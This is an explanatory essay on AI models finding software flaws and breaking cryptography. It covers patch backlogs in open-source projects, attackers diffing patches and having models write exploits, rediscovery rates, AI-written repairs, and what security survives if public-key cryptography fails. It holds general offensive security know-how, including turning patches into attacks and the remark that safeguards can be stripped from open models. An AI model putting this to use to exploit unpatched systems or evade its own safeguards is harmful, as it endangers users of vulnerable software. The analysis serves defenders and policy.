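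Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, but review limits only how fast reports go out. The security firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says reviewers had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by early October. Maintainers had patched just one in eight of the flaws reported to them, so faster review would mostly lengthen their queue. In May Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

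The October announcement introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to maintainers who sign up. No person reviews the reports first, so the maintainers have to check them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those he got from people, and sometimes better.

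The maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, were less impressed with the 45 reports they received at once on 5 November. Project lead Daniel Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

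Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the most persistent critic of Anthropic's figures. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, but maintainers usually know better than outsiders whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November, about a third of the number in the running count. He also found 1,654 duplicates.

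Companies that repair their own code have kept up much better. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in its Firefox browser in April, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than human testers'. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and it can send the repaired browser directly to users. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and companies that use their code then have to put the repairs into their own products.

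### A growing queue

Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 300. The queue grows by 700 a month, so 8,400 flaws are waiting after a year. If maintainers repair them in the order they arrive, a flaw confirmed at the end of that year waits 28 months to be repaired.

The queue soon grows too long for the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. Maintainers can repair 900 flaws in three months, and the queue exceeds 900 during the second month. From then on, anyone who published every flaw after 90 days would be publishing mostly unrepaired ones. Reports from OSS Scanner have no such deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

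Maintainers can shorten the wait for dangerous flaws by repairing those first. If only 100 of each month's 1,000 flaws are serious, a team that makes 300 repairs a month can fix all of them promptly, and only minor flaws have to wait. This works only if someone can identify the serious flaws with little effort. Claude's severity ratings would not be enough, since it placed almost every flaw in Garrity's comparison in the top two categories.

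Even the public national database of known flaws, which administrators use to set priorities, is overloaded. NIST added details such as severity to 42,000 entries in 2025 but can no longer do so for every new one, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). The agency now gives priority to flaws that attackers are using and to software that is critical or that the federal government uses.

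### How a patch helps attackers

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one. A repair for the OpenBSD flaw, for example, has to reject ranges with an impossible start, so anyone who reads it knows to send such a range to unpatched machines.

The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and AI has made this much easier. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs in web pages. The model produced 181 working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test did not measure how quickly a model could find a flaw from its patch alone, and an attack on the engine doesn't necessarily get past the browser's other defences.

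Attackers are now automating both steps. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in November Google found at least one operation that turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human involvement. The same month, attackers used a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, soon after it was disclosed. The flaw let them log in to certain accounts with any sufficiently long password. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

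Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google said that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual computers, for more than two months before the vendor fixed it. Other attackers rely on flaws that are already well known. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes an operation that targeted more than 1.4 million web domains through 27 catalogued flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. These cases show that the time from patch to attack varies widely, but they can't establish an average.

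Administrators can't simply install every update at once. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 100 in a typical month of 2025. Many organisations test updates first because of failures like the one in April, when a Microsoft update made some Windows servers restart repeatedly. Each day of testing now gives attackers more time to work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw.

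### Whether defenders win in the end

Optimists expect defenders to win because a given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws. Once programmers have fixed them, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now run them continuously on important open-source projects. The researchers expect the same of language models "eventually", as programmers use them to remove flaws before releasing new code. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, is more confident, saying in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

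However, the number of flaws that defenders have to fix depends on how good the attackers' models are. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. A program that one model can no longer break may have hundreds of flaws that the next can find. The curl results are more encouraging, since a scan of this heavily examined program found only low-severity flaws. But curl was still far from free of security flaws, as the project had confirmed 81 in 2026 by mid-November.

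Programs also keep changing. The curl project merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn. In the invented queue above, suppose there are 12,000 flaws and nobody adds more. The model finds them all in a year, and maintainers, who repair 300 a month, clear the queue 28 months later. But if new code adds 400 flaws a month, they never catch up. Defenders therefore need faster repairs or new code with fewer flaws. AI might help with both, but it also helps people write more code.

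A repair doesn't protect a device that nobody updates. Deutsche Telekom's head of connected devices told Help Net Security about forgotten equipment, some of which has to run for 20 years. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace a generation of its firewalls immediately. Flaws can also be hard to find on computers whose owners do apply patches. The same month, researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs. According to Hackaday, the tools organisations use to find vulnerable libraries, as they did with Log4Shell, won't detect it. Organisations have to replace Java everywhere it is installed, including inside containers, the sealed packages in which many companies run their programs.

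Repairs can probably keep pace with discovery in browsers and large cloud services, whose owners can fix the code and deliver the fix themselves. There is much less reason to expect this for volunteer projects and old devices, and an attacker with a good model needs only one neglected machine to enter a network.

### The harm so far

The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly than the number that researchers find. By mid-November 2026, the public catalogue had gained about 95,000 flaws that year, but only around 200 had entered CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Hackaday reports that Fortra, a security company, counted 26 Microsoft flaws on that list by October, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year showed no increase in exploited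 flaws over the year before. He also found that attackers had used almost none of the flaws from Glasswing.

On this evidence, the overall threat had not materially changed by mid-2026. This is important evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that mass discovery is safe. The lists include only attacks that someone has noticed, and a careful spy may go unnoticed for months, as the vCenter case shows. Anthropic had also kept its strongest model from the public during the spring and withheld the details of most of the flaws it had found. A leak of several thousand unrepaired flaws would be a much harder test of whether repairs can keep pace, as would a capable model without restrictions that criminals could use to find flaws themselves.

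### Letting the model write the repair

If human time limits the rate of repair, an obvious remedy is to have the system that finds a flaw fix it too. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was faster than open-source repair largely because companies were fixing their own code. The figure doesn't measure how many of the patches worked or caused new problems.

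Several of the 45 curl reports came with a proposed patch. Stenberg found that a few were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about, so a maintainer who applied every suggestion automatically would have made curl less safe.

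Checking an attack is much easier than checking a repair. If a model claims that an input crashes a program, a programmer can run the program on that input and see. In an earlier project, Anthropic used a tool that detects memory errors to check the flaws it sent to Mozilla, and all 112 proved real. A good patch has to stop every version of the attack without breaking anything users depend on, and no single run can show that. If a model misunderstood the code when it wrote the patch, it may also misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the patch. It would be safer to run the original attack against the patched program, run the project's existing tests, and then ask a different model or a person to try to get around the patch.

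Some programmers have tried rewriting whole programs instead. By November, people had used AI to produce at least two versions of curl in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, one of them for a claimed $8,600. Stenberg calculates that Rust would have prevented just 14 of the 81 flaws confirmed in curl in 2026. While AI agents were working on the $8,600 version, curl's developers made about 200 bug fixes that the copy did not receive.

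Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. For a web server that attackers can reach and its owner can quickly restore, an unreviewed patch may well be safer than waiting. For a machine that controls hospital equipment, a faulty patch could do more harm than the flaw, so it would be better to disconnect the machine from the internet until someone has tested the patch.

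## How soon someone else would find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else knows about it. Repairing a backlog of software flaws takes months, and replacing a broken algorithm takes years. If nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time, those who know about it can organise repairs in private. But if someone else is likely to find it within weeks, secrecy mainly stops users from protecting themselves.

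US officials face this question when they decide whether to report a software flaw to its vendor or keep it for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one.

### Two studies of software flaws

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery and got quite different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used data from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. The group held more than 200 programs for exploiting zero-days, dating from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since made public, and assumed that the holder of such a stock would remove those flaws at regular intervals. The rediscovery rate depended heavily on the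 interval. With removal every year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock in the median year. With removal every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, the rate was about 40%.

The yearly figure of 5.76% may understate the risk. Ablon and Bogart also estimated, from the 127 flaws with good enough dates, that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. Their model assumes a constant risk, so this implies about a 13% chance of disclosure each year, more than twice the yearly figure. Part of the gap may be because the yearly figures varied widely, and a few bad years raise an average without moving the median.

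In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, that people had reported to the makers of four open-source programs. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw before the patch became public.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
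| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues treat these as roughly annual rates. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The counts miss some rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, although two groups found it within days of each other. The counts can also be inflated, because some people report a flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. The first version of the paper, in July 2017, also included duplicates generated by Google's testing software. In that version, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws the NSA kept secret might explain up to a third of the zero-days seen in use each year. They dropped this estimate in October because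 nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps secret.

The two studies differ most over short periods. After three months, other people had found 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, against less than 1% of BUSBY's. There are several likely reasons:

- BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working attacks, while vendors receive reports of anything that looks serious.
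- About 60% of the flaws in the RAND data were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's, where outsiders can't read the code.
- Vendors pay rewards that draw many people to the same few programs, and these people often use the same automated tools. BUSBY's researchers may have searched in other ways.

Neither study counts spies or criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret, the case that matters most for users. The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked provide a little evidence. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against treating that as a 20% rate, since nobody knows how typical the five were.

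A low rediscovery rate also doesn't settle whether to keep a flaw secret. It may mean that a program has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one. Patching one flaw then protects users only slightly, because an attacker can find another. That reasoning favours keeping software flaws secret, but it wouldn't apply to a fast factoring method, because an attacker needs only one such method and replacing RSA would make that method useless.

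### From a yearly rate to a decade

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw is r each year, and that each year is independent of the last. The chance that someone finds it within t years is then 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. The two studies suggest trying values of about 6% and 15%:

| Years of secrecy | At 6% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15% |
| 3 | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | 27% | 56% |
| 10 | 46% | 80% |

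The flaw has an even chance of staying secret for about eleven years if the yearly chance of rediscovery is 6%, and for just over four years if it is 15%.

Even at the lower rate, someone holding 1,000 flaws should expect other people to find about 60 of them in the first year, without knowing which ones. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long a flaw stays secret, such as the type of programming error, and found none that was statistically significant. Their sample was small, so they may have missed one.

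The assumption of a constant rate fails if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half the flaws on a list each have a 29% chance per year of being found by someone else, and the other half have a 1% chance, for an average of 15%. After ten years, other people will have found about 53% of the flaws, compared with 80% if every flaw had a 15% chance, because most of the flaws left after the first few years are hard to find. A flaw that has stayed secret for five years is therefore probably less likely to be found in the next year than a new one, as long as people keep searching in the same way.

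A better tool can suddenly shorten the time before someone else finds a flaw. If someone had found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in 2010 and used its past survival to predict how long it would stay hidden, their estimate would not have accounted for Claude Mythos Preview, which later found it.

One discovery can also lead to others. Ablon and Bogart heard from exploit developers that an expert can often find a flaw from just a hint about which piece of code contains it, and that a published flaw draws many people to look for more nearby. Herr and colleagues describe two well-known researchers whose repeated reports of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner showed others where to look.

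### Secret discoveries in mathematics

No comparable study covers mathematical discoveries, but two well-documented cases show how long a secret one can last.

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, a special case of what is now called RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a method of key agreement in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the same kind of key agreement in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised RSA in 1977. GCHQ's lead over public researchers was therefore about six years for the idea, four for RSA and two for key agreement.

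Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974, about 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it, but IBM and the NSA kept it to themselves. To use it, an attacker encrypts pairs of inputs that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes the same key digits into both inputs, so the key cancels out of the difference, as the reused pad digits did in Venona. The attacker can then predict how the difference will probably change from round to round, and use the pairs that follow the prediction to work out parts of the key.

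The gap lasted 16 years partly because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. Those who did mostly examined DES, where IBM's changes had left the attack barely useful. The insiders' lead apparently didn't extend to linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It worked better against DES, and the designers had not strengthened the cipher against it.

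These cases can't establish a yearly rate of rediscovery. The public learns of a secret discovery only after someone repeats it or the holder admits to it, so the record omits any that are still hidden. The number of researchers has also grown enormously since the 1970s. SIDH, the protocol behind SIKE, went unbroken for eleven years before two teams released related attacks within weeks of each other, which doesn't fit a constant rate of independent discoveries.

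### Two proofs on one day

A closer coincidence involved two AI companies. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic made its announcement a few hours after OpenAI and said that its model had reached a nearly identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, called the timing a complete shock.

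Both dates come from the companies themselves. If each company had been equally likely to find the proof on any of 100 days, independently of the other, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 100. That makes a common cause plausible. The two models may have become capable enough at about the same time, and both companies had an obvious reason to try famous open problems. One company may also have heard that the other was making progress, though neither account suggests this. The match could also be luck. OpenAI alone had published hundreds of mathematical results that month, and among so many, some dates will coincide. Whether the dates match exactly matters less than that two rivals had nearly the same proof before either had announced anything.

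An earlier case shows how a rumour can lead to a second discovery. On 8 September, OpenAI said an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It used about 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars.

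Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI emphatically denied that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had influenced the result. He agreed the methods were similar, and said the model had developed the proof over the previous weekend.

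Even if Bubeck is entirely right, OpenAI's own account is worrying for anyone who plans to announce that a break exists but withhold the method. A rumour with no technical content was enough to start a search that succeeded in about a week. Few organisations could have paid for that search, so the immediate danger is that such a rumour leads another AI company or a government, rather than an ordinary criminal, to find the break.

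### Asking similar models the same question

CryptanalysisBench, the test by Fluri and colleagues, gives some idea of how often different models find the same flaw. The five models' success rates on full-strength schemes add up to roughly 45 breaks, but they broke only 14 different schemes. On average, each of these schemes was broken by about three of the five models. That is far more overlap than either study of human researchers found, but the comparison is unfair in one respect because every model received the same list of targets, while people choose their own.

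The overlap was smaller for the two design flaws. Two of the five models found one of them, and only one model found the other. Copies of a single model can also disagree, as they did over the key idea in the HAWK attack.

A rival can make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If a single run has a 1% chance of finding the break, ten independent runs have about a 10% chance and 500 have more than 99%. Rediscovery is therefore close to certain when several companies' models can find the break, people have an obvious reason to look for it, and they can pay for enough runs. People have a more obvious reason to look for a fast attack on RSA or elliptic curves than for almost anything else. A flaw in an obscure library might go unnoticed for years because nobody thinks to have a model check it.

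AI may also make the lower of the two 2017 rates obsolete. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers rarely found the same flaws partly because they used different techniques, and that even deeply buried flaws could show a high overlap if everyone searched in the same way. Spies, criminals and maintainers would be searching in the same way if they all used a few similar models.

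### When anyone can download a model that finds it

Companies that run their own models can refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them. They could also agree to block questions about a specific algorithm, though the block might reveal the target. These measures don't work with an openly released model, because people can remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers.

The time an open model takes to catch up with the model that found the break is therefore a rough upper limit on how long the break can stay secret, at least if the first model didn't need much luck to find it. If catching up took a year, the holder might have time to get browsers and large cloud services off the broken algorithm. Three months would barely cover the first updates. Even a year would be far too short to replace keys fixed in hardware.

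Open models were not far behind in CryptanalysisBench. GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, broke about half as many full-strength schemes as Mythos 5 and matched GPT-5.5 on the hardest weakened ones. These results provide little evidence about how soon others would find a break that only the very best model can find, since models with similar average scores may differ greatly on the hardest problems.

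The holder also can't tell how much of the delay has passed. The delay starts when the first capable model exists, which may be months before anyone asks that model the right question. If a company finds a break with a six-month-old model, half of a one-year delay has passed before the company begins to decide what to do.

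## What security would remain without public-key cryptography

If someone else finds a break before users have replaced the broken algorithm, users must rely on whatever still works. A fast factoring method would break RSA but not AES, while a fast method for solving every problem in NP would break both.

### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible "worlds", and no one has ruled out any of them. They differ partly in whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and people believe good hash functions have this property.

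| World | What is true there | What cryptography works |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Everything in use today |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
| Pessiland | Hard problems exist, but one-way functions don't | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but people almost never meet one | Almost none |
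| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP is easy | Almost none |

In Pessiland, people can produce hard problems but can't produce them together with their answers. Cryptography needs a hard problem whose answer is known to the honest user and can't be worked out by the attacker. In Heuristica, finding a hard problem takes about as long as solving it. Both worlds are about as bad for security as Algorithmica.

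Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 he saw no replacement if factoring and discrete logarithms became easy. Several candidates exist now, so losing RSA and elliptic curves would not leave us in Minicrypt. Even if every known public-key system failed, somebody might invent another, but until then people would have to live as if in Minicrypt.

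The definitions of the five worlds also don't specify how fast an "easy" method is. If the best method for NP problems took n¹⁰⁰ steps, we would be in Algorithmica, but AES keys would still be safe.

### Other public-key families

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on structured lattices, would replace RSA and elliptic curves. If structured lattices failed too, the best-tested alternative for encryption would be error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. In the system Robert McEliece published in 1978, the recipient chooses a code whose errors she can correct quickly and publishes a scrambled description of it. The sender uses that description to encode his message, then adds errors on purpose. The recipient can remove them, but the code looks random to anyone else, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random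 code.

Attacks on McEliece's system have improved little in almost fifty years. Its public key is at least 261 kilobytes, which is acceptable for a private network that sends the key once but too large for a browser that needs a fresh one for each connection. HQC, NIST's backup for ML-KEM, cuts the key to about two kilobytes by giving the error-correcting code a repeating pattern, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

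Unstructured lattices would suit the web better. Agreeing on a key with FrodoKEM, the best-known such system, takes about 31 kilobytes, compared with 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM at the same security level. Many web pages contain pictures larger than 31 kilobytes, so browsers could handle the extra data.

For signatures there are two more families. Isogenies are maps between elliptic curves, and SIKE used them. Multivariate schemes depend on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* compares one scheme from each with the existing standards:

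| Scheme | Based on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time (ML-DSA = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 |
| SQIsign | Isogenies | 65 | 148 | 300 |
| UOV | Multivariate equations | 66,576 | 96 | 0.3 |

SQIsign doesn't publish the extra points that made it possible to break SIKE, and cryptographers know of no attack on it that is better than brute force. But it is very complicated, and attackers have a lot of mathematics to explore. UOV, which dates from 1999, has huge keys. These would be tolerable where a browser stores them in advance, and Cloudflare estimates that all the keys a browser needs to check certificates would take up about eight megabytes. Cloudflare expects none of the new signature schemes to be ready in time for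 the current migration.

AI systems might help people decide which of these families to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI could hardly have become good at cryptanalysis at a better time, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. Unless we live in Minicrypt, he wrote, the best case is that people gain real confidence in the problems that survive.

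A long AI search could tell cryptographers more about a young scheme like SQIsign than about McEliece, which has already withstood decades of attacks. But the models that failed to break SIKE in CryptanalysisBench could miss a flaw in SQIsign too. People also have to check any attacks the models produce. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the bottleneck to become checking attacks rather than finding them. For the next few years, surviving an AI search seems a good reason to use a new scheme in a hybrid, but not to rely on it alone.

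### Signatures from hash functions

Digital signatures would survive in Minicrypt because they need only a one-way function. Leslie Lamport devised the simplest method around 1975. He recalls in *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010) that he proposed it as soon as Whitfield Diffie described the problem to him.

Suppose you want to sign a message of three bits. For each bit you choose two random secrets, one to reveal if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. You publish the hashes of all six. This example uses invented hashes, much shorter than real ones:

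| Bit | Secret for 0 | Its hash | Secret for 1 | Its hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 381 | 7204 | 926 | 1158 |
| Second | 540 | 3391 | 117 | 8862 |
| Third | 763 | 2047 | 205 | 6519 |

To sign 101, you reveal 926, 540 and 205. Anyone can hash these numbers and compare the results with the ones you published. To change the message to 100, a forger would need a number whose hash is 2047, and he can't find one if the function is one-way.

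You can use the key only once. If you also signed 110, you would reveal 117 and 763, and the forger could then sign 100 or 111 by mixing the two signatures. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint this way would require a public key of about 16 kilobytes and a signature half that size.

*A Certified Digital Signature* (Merkle, 1989) combined many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer hashes the keys together in pairs until one hash remains, as in Merkle Tree Certificates, and publishes only that hash. Each signature includes the few hashes that link its one-time key to the published hash. The firmware-signing schemes LMS and XMSS work this way, but the signer has to keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. A server restored from an old backup might use a key twice.

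SLH-DSA signers don't need a record of used keys. They have so many keys that they can pick one more or less at random with little risk of a repeat, and each key can safely sign a few messages. DI Management's *SLH-DSA Introduction* describes the arrangement as a tree of trees. According to NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), SLH-DSA's security depends on the presumed difficulty of finding an input that produces a given hash, and on a few related properties of hash functions.

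NIST says the version of SLH-DSA with the smallest signatures needs 2.2 million hash computations to sign, which takes almost half a second on a processor that computes five million a second. Another version signs about twenty times faster, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes long. For certificates, software and firmware, NIST plans versions with smaller signatures and a limit of about 17 million signatures per key.

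These drawbacks hardly matter for a software update of many megabytes, or for a passport that a government signs once. Cryptocurrencies could use hash-based signatures too. The Block reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, saw Anthropic's lattice papers as vindicating Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to depend only on hash functions.

Signatures can't keep anything secret, however. In Minicrypt a browser could confirm that it had reached the customer's bank, but the browser and the bank couldn't agree on a secret key over a public network, so the customer couldn't safely send her password. News sites and software downloads would work much as they do now, but without privacy.

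### Keys from a trusted centre

AES would still protect people who shared a key, but getting keys to them would be difficult. If every pair of users among 1,000 needed a separate key, they would need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 keys. If each user instead shared one key with a trusted centre, they would need 1,000.

Kerberos, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that many office networks use for logins, works this way. Leaving out some details, Alice contacts Bob as follows:

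1. She tells the centre that she wants to talk to Bob.
2. The centre makes up a new key. It encrypts one copy with Alice's key and another with Bob's, and sends both to her.
3. Alice decrypts her copy and forwards the other, called a ticket, to Bob.
4. Bob decrypts the ticket, and they now share a key.

The centre has every key, so it can read everything. A thief who steals its list of keys can do the same, and can also read conversations he recorded earlier. Users could reduce this risk by combining keys from three centres, because a thief would then need all three lists.

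Phone companies and banks already manage symmetric keys for billions of people. A SIM card contains a key that the phone company also holds, and the chip in a payment card shares one with the bank that issued it. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported that British and American spies had broken into the computers of Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, to copy keys in bulk. Gemalto said a break-in had probably happened but denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys.

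Key centres could therefore secure online banking, phone calls and company networks, where users already deal with an institution that can give them a key. A shopper could also use an unfamiliar website securely if she and the shop used the same centre. Private messaging would lose the most protection. Friends could exchange keys when they met, but anyone writing to a stranger would have to trust a centre not to read the messages, and governments would have an obvious reason to demand access.

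### Merkle's puzzles

In Minicrypt, strangers could still agree on a key without a centre, but an attacker could find it with only moderately more work than they spent agreeing on it. Ralph Merkle proposed the idea in 1974 for a course at Berkeley, and the instructor rejected it (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008, *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*).

In a small version, Alice secretly picks ten numbers between 1 and 100 and sends Bob their hashes. Bob hashes numbers from the same range until one matches, which takes about ten tries. He tells Alice which hash matched, and the number behind it becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees that hash but has to try about fifty numbers to find the key. With larger ranges, users who do n steps force the attacker to do about n² steps.

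If Alice and Bob each do 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, the attacker needs about 2⁶⁰. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) mentions a specialised machine that computes 14 trillion hashes a second, which would finish the attacker's 2⁶⁰ steps in about a day. At ten bytes per hash, Alice would also have to send about 10 gigabytes for each key.

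If Alice and Bob each ran such a machine for one second, an attacker with the same machine would need more than 200,000 years to find their key. But Alice would have to send more than 100 terabytes, and sending a courier with a key would be easier. Haitner and colleagues proved that protocols that share certain features of Merkle's must send this much data.

A cleverer design won't help much. Barak and Mahmoody proved that if users compute n hashes, an attacker can find the key with at most a fixed multiple of n² hashes. Their proof assumes that the protocol makes no use of how the hash function works inside. The public-key systems in use today do better because they rely on algebra, which may also help attackers break them.

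A quantum computer would remove even this advantage from Merkle's original protocol, though researchers have found variants that keep some of it. His puzzles could not secure ordinary web traffic. At best, two organisations might use them to set up one long-lasting key, with a great deal of computation.

### When ciphers and hash functions fail too

In Algorithmica, a computer that could check a key could also find it, so AES, hash functions and hash-based signatures would fail along with RSA. Impagliazzo concluded that there would be "no way of telling different people or computers apart by informational means", so identification would have to depend on physical measurements. This is slightly overstated, because two methods resist unlimited computing power, though both use up secret random digits that the sender and receiver already share.

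Without public-key cryptography, a one-time pad would still keep messages secret as long as nobody reused it. Soviet clerks made that mistake in the Venona telegrams. The pad doesn't prevent tampering, though. Suppose a bank adds the pad digits 6593 to the amount 0100, column by column without carrying, and sends 6693. An attacker who guesses that the amount starts with 0 can change the first digit sent to 5. The recipient then subtracts the pad and gets 9100 instead of 0100.

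The other method detects such changes. The two sides share secret numbers a and b, and the sender attaches a tag to each message m:

tag = (a × m + b) mod 101

If a = 17, b = 40 and m = 5, the sum is 17 × 5 + 40 = 125, and the tag is 24, the remainder after dividing by the prime 101. An attacker who sees 5 and 24 learns almost nothing useful, because every possible value of a fits with exactly one value of b. For any other message, all 101 tags are equally likely, so he has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right one. With a 128-bit prime, his chance is about 1 in 10³⁸. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman developed methods of this kind in the late 1970s. The sender needs fresh secret digits for each message, but only a few, even if the message is long.

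Encryption uses far more digits, since the pad must be as long as everything the two sides send. Someone has to generate the digits from a physical source such as electronic noise, because an attacker could predict the output of any program. A courier then delivers a copy. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked this way, with pads on paper tape that each country delivered through its embassy.

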